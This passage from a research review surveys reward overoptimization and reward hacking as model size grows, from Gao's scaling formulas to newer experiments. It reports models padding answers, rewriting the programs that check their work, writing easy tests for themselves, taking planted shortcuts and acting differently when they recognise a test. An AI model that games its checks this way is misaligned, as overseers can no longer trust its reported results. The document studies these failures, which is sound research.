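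For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the gold score is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. Setting it to zero gives the distance at the peak, and putting that distance back into the formula gives the height:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The gold score peaks at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, which one caption in the paper mislabels as the maximum score. At twice that distance, the policy has lost all the gold score it gained.

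For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

The exponential makes this peak very sensitive to $\beta$. The next table uses invented constants and lowers $\beta$ by a fifth for each method.

| Method | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Distance $d$ at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
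|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 ($n \approx 150$) | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 ($n \approx 1{,}400$) | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.16 | 8.4 | 70 | 1.34 |

With best-of-n sampling, the lower $\beta$ raises the peak by a quarter and moves it to about nine times as many sampled answers. With reinforcement learning, it raises the peak by half. The difference between these reward models would be hard to see under light optimization, because the two best-of-n curves are only 0.01 apart at $n = 2$. They are 0.5 apart at $n = 60{,}000$.

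### What changed with size

In Gao's experiment, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the parameter count, for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ also changed smoothly with size for best-of-n sampling, but a single value fitted every proxy for reinforcement learning.

At $d = 1$ the logarithm is zero, so the formula gives every reward model the same gold score, $\alpha$. Small and large reward models would then be about equally useful for a policy that stays close to its starting point, and larger ones would be more useful only as the policy moves further away.

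More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though the trends in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point they all improved, the larger ones generally faster. Larger proxies didn't need much less data to reach that point, although this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results. Training on four times as many comparisons clearly raised the gold score, but going through the same data four times didn't raise it at all. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later fitted a law in which the peak gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

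Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this. If it were true, a large reward model would be more robust only because it is more accurate, and developers could get the same protection by collecting more data.

Gao and colleagues tested whether larger policies overoptimize more by optimizing policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, and then against one with 3 billion. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. One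 explanation they offer is that reinforcement learning from human feedback works like Bayesian inference with the original policy as the prior, so a larger policy just provides a better prior.

Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) surveys the evidence on size and lists this result alongside work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents often got more proxy reward and less true reward.

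KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold peak. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence and had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

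### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the help of a classification of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the mildest kind, called regressional, the proxy score equals the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, an answer with proxy score $s$ has an expected gold score of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

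In the earlier example, where the score was quality plus 0.3 times length, this fraction is $1/1.09$, or 92%, and the other 8% of each increase in score comes from length. The fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions selecting for a higher proxy score never lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues connect this effect with $\alpha$, and interpret the difference between the proxy's rate of increase and $\alpha$ as the part of the optimization that selects for noise.

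Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, which occur when optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that more length is always good. The policy can then write answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer adds quality. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, the researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. They attribute most of $\beta$ to failures of this kind, and take its decline as reward models get larger as a sign that larger models are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

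A reward model that favours length can also score responses too highly inside the range of its training data, because the policy can add words without adding information. Gao and colleagues call this causal Goodhart and expect its effect on their curves to look much like that of noise.

A lower $\beta$ is evidence that larger proxies are harder to overoptimize, but only indirect evidence that they rely less on length. Less reliance on length is a plausible explanation, but the researchers tracked scores and divergence and didn't measure which features each policy exploited.

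If the interpretation is right, fresh labels should help with the same problem as size. Suppose developers split the optimization into $k$ rounds of equal length and train a new reward model on the current policy's answers before each round. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d + \beta_{\text{RL}}\log k).$$

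The extra rounds add $\beta d \log k$. A larger reward model has a smaller $\beta$, so it gains less from fresh labels at any given distance.

The last kind in the classification is adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this and warned that their laws may break down for policies that can. Current models are far more capable, so extrapolating from these curves is risky.

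### What gold labels leave out

The labels in Gao's experiment were correct by construction, because the gold model's score defined which answer was better. The data therefore couldn't contain systematic label errors, which a larger reward model might copy more faithfully. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

The gold model was itself trained on human comparisons, so it presumably has some biases. If it overrates long answers, a proxy that overrates them to the same degree counts as perfectly accurate. The experiment therefore measures how well a proxy copies the gold model under optimization. The largest proxy also had the same architecture as the gold model and half as many parameters, which may have made copying it easier than learning from people would be.

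Random disagreement was also missing. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues with 25% label noise, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. In that experiment, best-of-$n$ sampling made the answers worse once $n$ exceeded 16.

### Training one policy with four reward models

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, includes a test with real preference data and much larger reward models. The team trained four reward models built on Qwen2.5, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 82,000 preference pairs. Most of the pairs had human labels. For the rest, a stronger language model answered a slightly altered version of the question, and this off-topic answer was labeled the worse one. All four reward models did well on RewardBench, a standard set of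 test pairs.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy on its hard chat pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 92.0% | 85.1% |
| 14B | 93.2% | 87.7% |
| 32B | 93.6% | 89.0% |
| 72B | 95.2% | 89.7% |

The researchers used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy in the same way. With the 7-billion reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. With the 72-billion one, answer length stayed much more stable. The reward models differed by three points on test pairs, but the policies behaved very differently in training, as one would expect from Gao's curves.

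The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model also scored highest on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts. Its lead was clearest after a statistical adjustment for style. The adjustment greatly lowered the score of the policy trained with the 7-billion model, so a good part of that policy's apparent improvement was in style. The 72-billion model also raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, by about three points more than the smallest reward model did. On programming, the choice of reward model changed the score by less than one point.

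Small reward models also made training less stable. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, training initially collapsed soon after about 350 steps. Wang, Lee and colleagues extended this to 550 steps by averaging the loss over whole answers instead of single words, and to 950 by also squeezing the rewards into a fixed range, which limits the influence of extreme scores. The second change raised the ordinary ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-adjusted score fell from 46.6 to 45.8 and AIME accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.2%. The longer training apparently improved the style of the answers but worsened their substance. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, training was stable without these measures, and the results were slightly better without them.

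The study is consistent with Gao's finding, but it doesn't test the formulas, because it has no gold score and doesn't plot results against KL divergence. It also tested the reward model under fairly mild conditions. The researchers took their prompts from the reward model's training data, because prompts from elsewhere had often made training unstable, and they left out mathematics, where they trusted the reward model less.

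The 72-billion-parameter model's robustness did not come from the forum votes described in the last section. When Wang, Lee and colleagues started from the reward model trained on those 15 million comparisons, the resulting model was ahead early in training but ended slightly behind on RewardBench, at 94.1%.

### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, apply Gao's design to generative reward models, which read two answers and write down which is better instead of scoring each one. The task was writing short stories. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. It then labelled about 22,000 pairs of stories, and the researchers used these labels to train generative reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each of these models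 compared pairs of new stories from a policy, and the policy was trained on the model's choices with DPO.

Raychev and colleagues trained two versions of each judge, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that reasoned first. They rated the resulting policies on the Elo scale from chess, with the gold model deciding each match. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger judges produced better policies when they gave their verdicts immediately. The policy's five best checkpoints averaged 1,467 points with the 4-billion judge, 1,513 with the 8-billion judge and 1,630 with the 14-billion judge. At those ratings, the gold model would prefer a story from the policy trained with the 14-billion judge over one from the policy trained with the 4-billion judge about 72% of the time. Enlarging the judge therefore still helped when it already had more parameters than the policy.

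Larger judges generally helped in the reasoning version too, but less consistently. The 8-billion-parameter judge led to a score of 1,488 and the 14-billion-parameter one to 1,437.

The study also found that a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs was a poor guide to the quality of the policy it trained. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced the worse policy, measured by its highest gold rating. An earlier checkpoint of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. This counts against Gao's idea that equally accurate reward models are equally robust, although validation loss and accuracy aren't quite the same thing.

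One run with a reasoning judge showed clear overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions are comparable. With the same type of judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy's at around step 320. Gao and colleagues found that their two policies peaked together, but they compared them by KL divergence rather than by training step.

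The gold model is a weak point here too. It scores stories without reasoning, and may share the preferences of judges that do the same. When Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from policies trained by the non-reasoning judges 42 times, close to half. At the peak of one successful run, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. The gold model still rated these stories highly, though few readers would call that good writing. Larger judges may do better partly because they reproduce such blind spots more closely, since they come from the same model family as the gold model and were trained on its labels. Each configuration was also run only once, so we can't tell how much of the irregularity among reasoning judges is due to chance.

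### Earlier and more mixed results

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, a 32-billion-parameter reward model gave better results than a 9-billion-parameter one on reasoning but worse results on AlignBench's chat questions. Its advantage on reasoning was small. Before RLHF, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7% on five reasoning and knowledge tests. With four sampled answers per prompt, the average rose to 52.3% with the smaller reward model and 53.5% with the larger one. With sixteen answers, the averages were 53.0% and 53.6%, so the larger model's lead shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6.

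The labels may explain the difference between reasoning and chat. The reward models learned from answers marked correct or incorrect for mathematics and programming, and from preferences for chat. If a larger reward model reproduces its labels more faithfully, including any errors in them, it should help most where the labels are reliable. The paper's speculation about noisy preference labels is consistent with this, but the evidence comes from a single pair of reward models.

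The reward rose steadily throughout training, while results on most reasoning tests soon levelled off. Larger policies also gained less, as in Gao's experiment. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. A policy that starts out better has less to learn from the same reward model, so a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean more exploitation.

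Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, compared process reward models of different sizes on mathematics problems. These models score each step of a solution instead of the whole. To label a step without human help, they had a language model finish the solution 16 times from that point and counted how often it reached the right answer. They used the reward models to pick the best of $n$ solutions from one policy, which by itself solved 29.4% of the problems in a standard test set.

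| Solutions to choose from | Correct with the 1B reward model | Correct with the 3B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 37.7% |
| 16 | 37.0% | 38.9% |
| 32 | 36.4% | 40.8% |
| 64 | 36.3% | 41.9% |

The smaller model stopped improving once it had more than 16 solutions to choose from, while the larger one was still improving at 64. The smaller model's decline was only 0.7 points, and repeated runs varied by about as much, so Zhang and colleagues' description of it as severe reward hacking is too strong. The difference in how long each model kept improving is much clearer. A reward model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as the 3-billion one on these problems, but on an easier test set it gained more than either smaller model from having 64 solutions to choose from instead of 4.

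The 8-billion-parameter reward model was also tested on solutions from a stronger policy, one that solved 66.2% of the problems unaided. Choosing from 8 solutions raised accuracy to 70.4%, but choosing from 64 brought no further gain. With a simpler way of turning the 16 attempts into a score, accuracy fell from 69.3% with 16 solutions to 68.3% with 64. The reward model's training labels came from a weaker language model. If that model couldn't finish a solution from some step, the step got a low score, even if a stronger policy could easily have finished it. A larger reward model trained on the same labels would learn the same low scores.

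## Larger policies trained on a fixed, flawed reward

Training a larger policy on the same flawed reward can reduce reward hacking or make it worse. Gao and colleagues found that two policies of different sizes overoptimized about equally, but in an earlier study of simulated control tasks, larger policies often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Recent experiments with language models have also had mixed results, partly because larger models can be better at both honest work and cheating.

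### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and insulin treatment for diabetes, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each proxy with a true reward, trained policies on the proxy alone, and then measured the true reward. They measured capability mainly by network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

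| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as policies grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
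| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting in place of the game score | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. The kind of flaw seems to matter. The true reward fell in one of the four cases where the flawed reward gave the right goals the wrong weights, and in four of the five where it measured the wrong quantity or covered too small an area.

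The clearest example is a task in which cars merge onto a highway from a ramp. The proxy reward was average speed, but the true goal was a short commute. Smaller policies learned to merge while slowing the other cars only slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp, so the cars on the highway never had to slow down.

An invented example shows why this raises the proxy, average speed. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second. If another car merges, they slow down and all 21 drive at 25. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the other 20 stay at 30 and the average speed is 28.6. But if stopping means the car takes five minutes to cover a kilometre that the others cover in 33 seconds, the average travel time is 46 seconds, compared with 40 if it had merged.

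Stopping the car is a different kind of behavior from merging, so it is hard to predict from a trend among smaller policies. Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions. They tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, usually a fairly small one. Each detector did little better than chance on at least one of the flawed rewards.

Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the simulations, even after training. The exception was the proxy that used speed in place of commuting time. Developers who check only that a proxy correlates with their goal could therefore miss most of these failures.

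### Other kinds of capability

Pan and colleagues varied three other aspects of capability, each in a single simulation. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had not lowered the true reward when the proxy had this kind of flaw, so longer training can apparently expose a problem that extra size doesn't.

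In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More accurate information about infections had a similar but weaker effect in the COVID simulation. These results don't quite fit the usual picture, in which a capable policy exploits a flaw to get more proxy reward.

Two of the five failures also depend heavily on the choice of true reward. In the insulin simulation, the larger policies did more to reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They failed only because the true reward was the cost of treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the price of about 4,200 units. A patient who cared mainly about health would have preferred the larger policies.

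The larger COVID policy imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its failure was political, since people may resent restrictions imposed before they see signs of a crisis. That failure is easier to defend than the traffic failures.

In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded survival and penalized shooting worked fairly well. Larger policies flew more skilfully, survived longer and gained points by passing checkpoints, so the true reward rose along with the proxy. However, some policies found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

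### Honest solutions and exploits

Pan's policies were small networks that had to learn both the task and any exploit from scratch. A language model has usually learned much about both before reinforcement learning begins, which changes the effect we should expect model size to have.

The usual training objective combines a high score with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The policy that maximizes it gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy solves a problem honestly with probability $p$ and uses an exploit with probability $q$. After training, the ratio between them is

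$$\frac{\pi(\text{exploit})}{\pi(\text{honest})} = \frac{q}{p}\; e^{(r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{honest}})/\beta}.$$

The next table applies this to three invented policies. Its last three columns give the exploit's share of the two kinds of answer after training.

| Starting policy | Honest at start | Exploit at start | Equal rewards | Exploit ahead by $3\beta$ | Exploit ahead by $6\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
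| Small | 2% | 0.5% | 20% | 83% | 99% |
| Large, much better at the task | 40% | 1% | 2% | 33% | 91% |
| Large, mainly better at the exploit | 4% | 4% | 50% | 95% | over 99% |

A larger policy hacks less if its chance of solving the problem has grown by more than its chance of finding the exploit. If the exploit and honest work earn equal rewards, their starting proportions persist however weak the penalty is. When the exploit earns more, a weak enough penalty leads a policy of any size to use mostly the exploit. Weakening the penalty, by lowering $\beta$, has much the same effect as training for longer.

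The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training may never reach. Training can also reinforce an exploit only after it appears in a sampled answer, so a rare exploit may go unused for a whole run.

### A weak verifier misled policies of every size

For questions without a single right answer, developers can base the reward on a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. A language model, the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the verifier credits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier. Three stronger models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

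To track hacking, the researchers looked at criteria that the weak verifier credited at one checkpoint but not 25 training steps earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three stronger models rejected it. At every policy size, about 39% of new credits were wrong at the first checkpoint, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training.

All three policies reached similar rewards from the weak verifier, but the larger ones scored higher when the stronger models graded them. The gap between proxy and reference reward was therefore smaller for the larger policies, even though wrong credits made up a similar share of new gains at all three sizes.

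The share of wrong credits is a slightly flawed measure because a criterion counts as newly credited whenever the verifier accepts it again after a lapse. Recurring mistakes could therefore make up more of the total once real progress slows. But this can't fully explain the rise in the share, because when Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. Changing the verifier affected the share far more than making the policy over four times as large.

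The weak verifier was easy to exploit because it often credited answers that met only part of a criterion, or that covered the right topic without making the required claim. A policy can score higher against such a verifier just by mentioning more things, and the 7-billion-parameter policy's answers became about four times as long. If even the smallest policy can easily find a flaw, there is little reason to expect a larger one to exploit it more.

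The timing of the decline is less clear. The stronger models' scores peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one. But step 400 was the largest policy's last checkpoint, so its scores might have fallen later. The study had only one run per size, which is too few to show whether the decline starts later for larger policies.

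A higher score from the stronger models doesn't prove that an answer is better either, because they used the same rubrics. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the stronger verifier, the three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78% without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and little to errors or padding it should avoid.

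### Less hacking in larger vision-language models

Size helped more in an experiment with models that answer questions about images. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. Another also depended on whether the output contained keywords from a reference answer.

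A much larger Qwen3-VL model judged how many of the trained policy's answers showed reward hacking. It also used a ten-point scale to compare the quality of each answer with that of the policy's answer before reinforcement learning.

| Policy size | Hacking with the form-only reward | Hacking with the keyword reward | Average change in quality with the keyword reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | +0.21 |
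| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | +0.48 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | +0.01 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | +0.22 |

Hacking fell as model size increased under both rewards, although with the form-only reward it barely changed between 8 and 32 billion parameters. That reward also lowered average answer quality at every size, by 0.98 points in the smallest model and 0.64 in the largest. Even at 32 billion parameters, 55% of answers were worse than before reinforcement learning.

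A policy can hack less often than another and still improve less in training. The 32-billion-parameter policy trained on the form-only reward hacked less often than the 2-billion-parameter policy trained on the keyword reward, but training made the larger policy's answers worse on average and the smaller policy's answers better.

The hacking rate includes flaws that a policy already had before reinforcement learning, so it may fall with size partly because larger policies start out better. Yao and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers whose proxy reward had risen in training. Hacking was more common among these than among all answers at both 2 and 32 billion parameters, so training evidently reinforced hacks in the largest model too.

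The keyword reward gives a policy some credit for knowing the right answer, which a larger model is more likely to know. Knowledge helps much less with the form-only reward, because refusing a harmless question can score higher than answering it. This is probably why using a larger policy didn't make the form-only reward safe to train on.

Another reward added a bonus for mentioning visual evidence but checked only for keywords, so a policy could get the bonus by naming objects without using them to answer the question. This reward raised hacking by 2 to 3 points over the plain keyword reward at every model size. The largest model therefore didn't exploit the extra flaw noticeably more than the smallest.

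In a stress test on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The effect of size depended on the training algorithm. The hacking rate stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO, fell from 67% at 2 billion parameters to 46% at 8 billion with DAPO, and ranged from 48% to 53% with GRPO. All these results come from a single model family. The judge belonged to the same family, so it may have missed flaws that the models share.

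### Loopholes that a policy has to discover

Chatbots pad answers or refuse questions fairly often, but they rewrite the program that checks their work much less often. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this rarer behavior in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic puzzle in two program files. One file contains some numbers and a target to reach, and the other checks the solution. A model can solve the puzzle, change the numbers or target, or make the check pass automatically.

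Only two of eight models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Other models with up to 8 billion parameters got better at solving the puzzles. The 3-billion-parameter model always cheated by changing the target to match a sum it could do.

The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. During reinforcement learning, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters then cheated in over 80% of their answers, while two with 3 and 4 billion stayed below 20%. But Llama 3.1, which also has 8 billion parameters, hardly cheated, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

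Smaller models also cheated when the fine-tuning data contained a higher share of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. One 3-billion-parameter model, whose cheating rate had stayed below 20% in the original experiment, reached about 80% in all three versions. The 5% version contained 100 cheating examples, fewer than the roughly 190 in the original data, so the number of cheating examples can't explain the increase. The models also had far fewer honest solutions to learn from, which may have made cheating relatively easier.

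In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own easy tests. The researchers recorded the step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. Models could reach it sooner if they sampled more answers per problem or trained on the easy problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for later, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with the hacks.

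They also built a simulator of how training changes a model's behaviour and fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model. Given how often the larger model solved or hacked each problem before training, the simulator predicted the typical takeover step in that model's runs with an average error of 11%. This suggests that the two models responded to training similarly, and that size mattered largely because it affected what each model could do before training. Both models are small, though, so this may not hold for frontier models.

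The length of training matters most for rare exploits. A typical step in these runs used 256 sampled answers. If a policy produces an exploit once in 100,000 answers, it has a 64% chance of producing it at least once in 400 steps. If it produces the exploit once in a million answers, the chance is 10%. A larger policy that tries unusual approaches more often could therefore find a loophole that a smaller policy would miss in a run of the same length.

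### A reversal at 70 billion parameters

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* found that, at 70 billion parameters, training models on their own labels weakened a spurious correlation between mentions of a restaurant's ambience and its rating, but made reward hacking worse. The researchers had first fine-tuned the models to show each flaw. None of the ten reward-hacking runs at that size reduced hacking, and the rate rose by 23 percentage points on average.

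If the ten runs had been independent and each had the smaller models' 58% chance of reducing hacking, all ten would have failed about one time in 6,000. But they weren't independent, because they tested five methods on two versions of the same model, with one run for each combination.

The larger models also trained for longer than the smaller reward-hacking models, making 20 passes through the data rather than three, though at half the learning rate, so they may have learned to hack more thoroughly for reasons other than size. The paper instead suggests that larger models carry out hacks more coherently, so training on their own answers reinforces the behaviour.

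In another experiment, the researchers replaced half of an 8-billion-parameter model's labels with answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and most of the reduction in hacking disappeared. The trained model's size hadn't changed, so the reversal at 70 billion parameters may be partly due to the source of the labels.

The improvement on restaurant reviews is easier to explain, because a large model can identify a reviewer's opinion quite well without relying on the mention of ambience. Its own labels may therefore partly correct the shortcut it learned earlier. But these experiments didn't train policies against a fixed reward, so they give only indirect evidence about that case.

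### Hacking rates across recent frontier models

In at least one recent test, a newer frontier model cheated less often than its predecessor. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took a planted shortcut in 57% of runs on one task, while its successor, Fable 5.2, took it in 34%. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5.

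Adding one sentence to the start of the prompt, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model's low rates may therefore partly reflect its ability to recognize a test. The model also exploited an accidental flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark, and peralice thinks it takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. These findings are very tentative, according to the post.

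Anthropic's own measurements also indicate a change in how models respond to tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used evidence from inside its models to judge how often awareness of being tested influenced a choice. Anthropic found such influence in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the models' behaviour.

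These Mythos figures probably apply to the Fable models too, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Fable and Mythos as the same model with different safeguards. The card also reports better coding and scientific reasoning than in earlier models, so a comparison between generations can't show that size caused a change in cheating, even if the newer model is larger.

The training rewards also change between model generations, because developers look for loopholes and fix them. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 post in which Anthropic reported that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace its ability to filter or fix them. So a model's hacking rate can rise because the model is better at finding loopholes or because its developers left more of them unfixed.

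## Shortcuts in the prompt, and models used as judges

Developers can prompt an ordinary language model to grade answers instead of training a reward model. The prompt describes what makes an answer good and sometimes includes a few graded examples. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li et al., 2024) calls a judge's shortcuts instinctive if they come from its training and acquired if it learns them from the examples.

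Two studies from 2023 and 2024 found that larger models relied more on shortcuts when their prompts contained examples. Tests from 2025 and 2026 of models used as judges don't show a single trend. Larger judges are usually more accurate, but a 72-billion-parameter judge gave credit to empty answers about five times as often as a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

### Planting a shortcut in the examples

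Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether models pick up shortcuts this way. They showed models a few reviews labelled positive or negative and asked them to label a new one.

The researchers chose a trigger unrelated to sentiment, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", and added it to the examples with one label, for instance positive. A model could then predict the labels from the content of the reviews or from the trigger. To find out which it used, the researchers added the trigger to new reviews with the opposite label. A model that relies on the trigger would label these negative reviews positive.

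Adding the trigger only to the prompt or only to the new reviews had little effect on accuracy, so a large drop must come from the link between trigger and label. The table gives accuracy for OPT, a family of models from 2022, averaged over three datasets of reviews and one of offensive posts.

| OPT model | No trigger | Trigger is a word | Trigger is a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.5% |
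| 2.7B | 82.7% | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| 6.7B | 86.8% | 77.4% | 57.3% |
| 13B | 90.0% | 71.1% | 57.1% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. The results with the word support this, but almost entirely because of the largest model, which lost 19 points while the others lost 5 to 9. With the sentence, every model lost around 30 points, and the largest still scored higher than the smallest.

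The researchers also compared two sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. With the word as the trigger, the larger version lost 34 points on average and the smaller one lost 1. But the smaller one scored about 50% without a trigger, so it had learned hardly anything from the examples, and there is no reason to expect it to have learned the trigger.

In another task, models had to find a film director's name in a text. The examples in the prompt had a marker on both sides of the director's name, but the test had it around an actor's name instead. When the marker was a word, OPT lost 15.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 6.6 at 13 billion. Tang and colleagues describe larger models as more vulnerable in both tasks, but these OPT results suggest the opposite.

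### The Shortcut Suite

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) put the misleading feature in the test questions instead of the examples. Their Shortcut Suite covers six shortcuts, mostly in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Three come from HANS, the word-overlap test that Tu and colleagues used.

The next table shows how often the chat versions of Llama 2, released in 2023, recognized that the second sentence didn't follow. Each figure is an average over the three HANS shortcuts.

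| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
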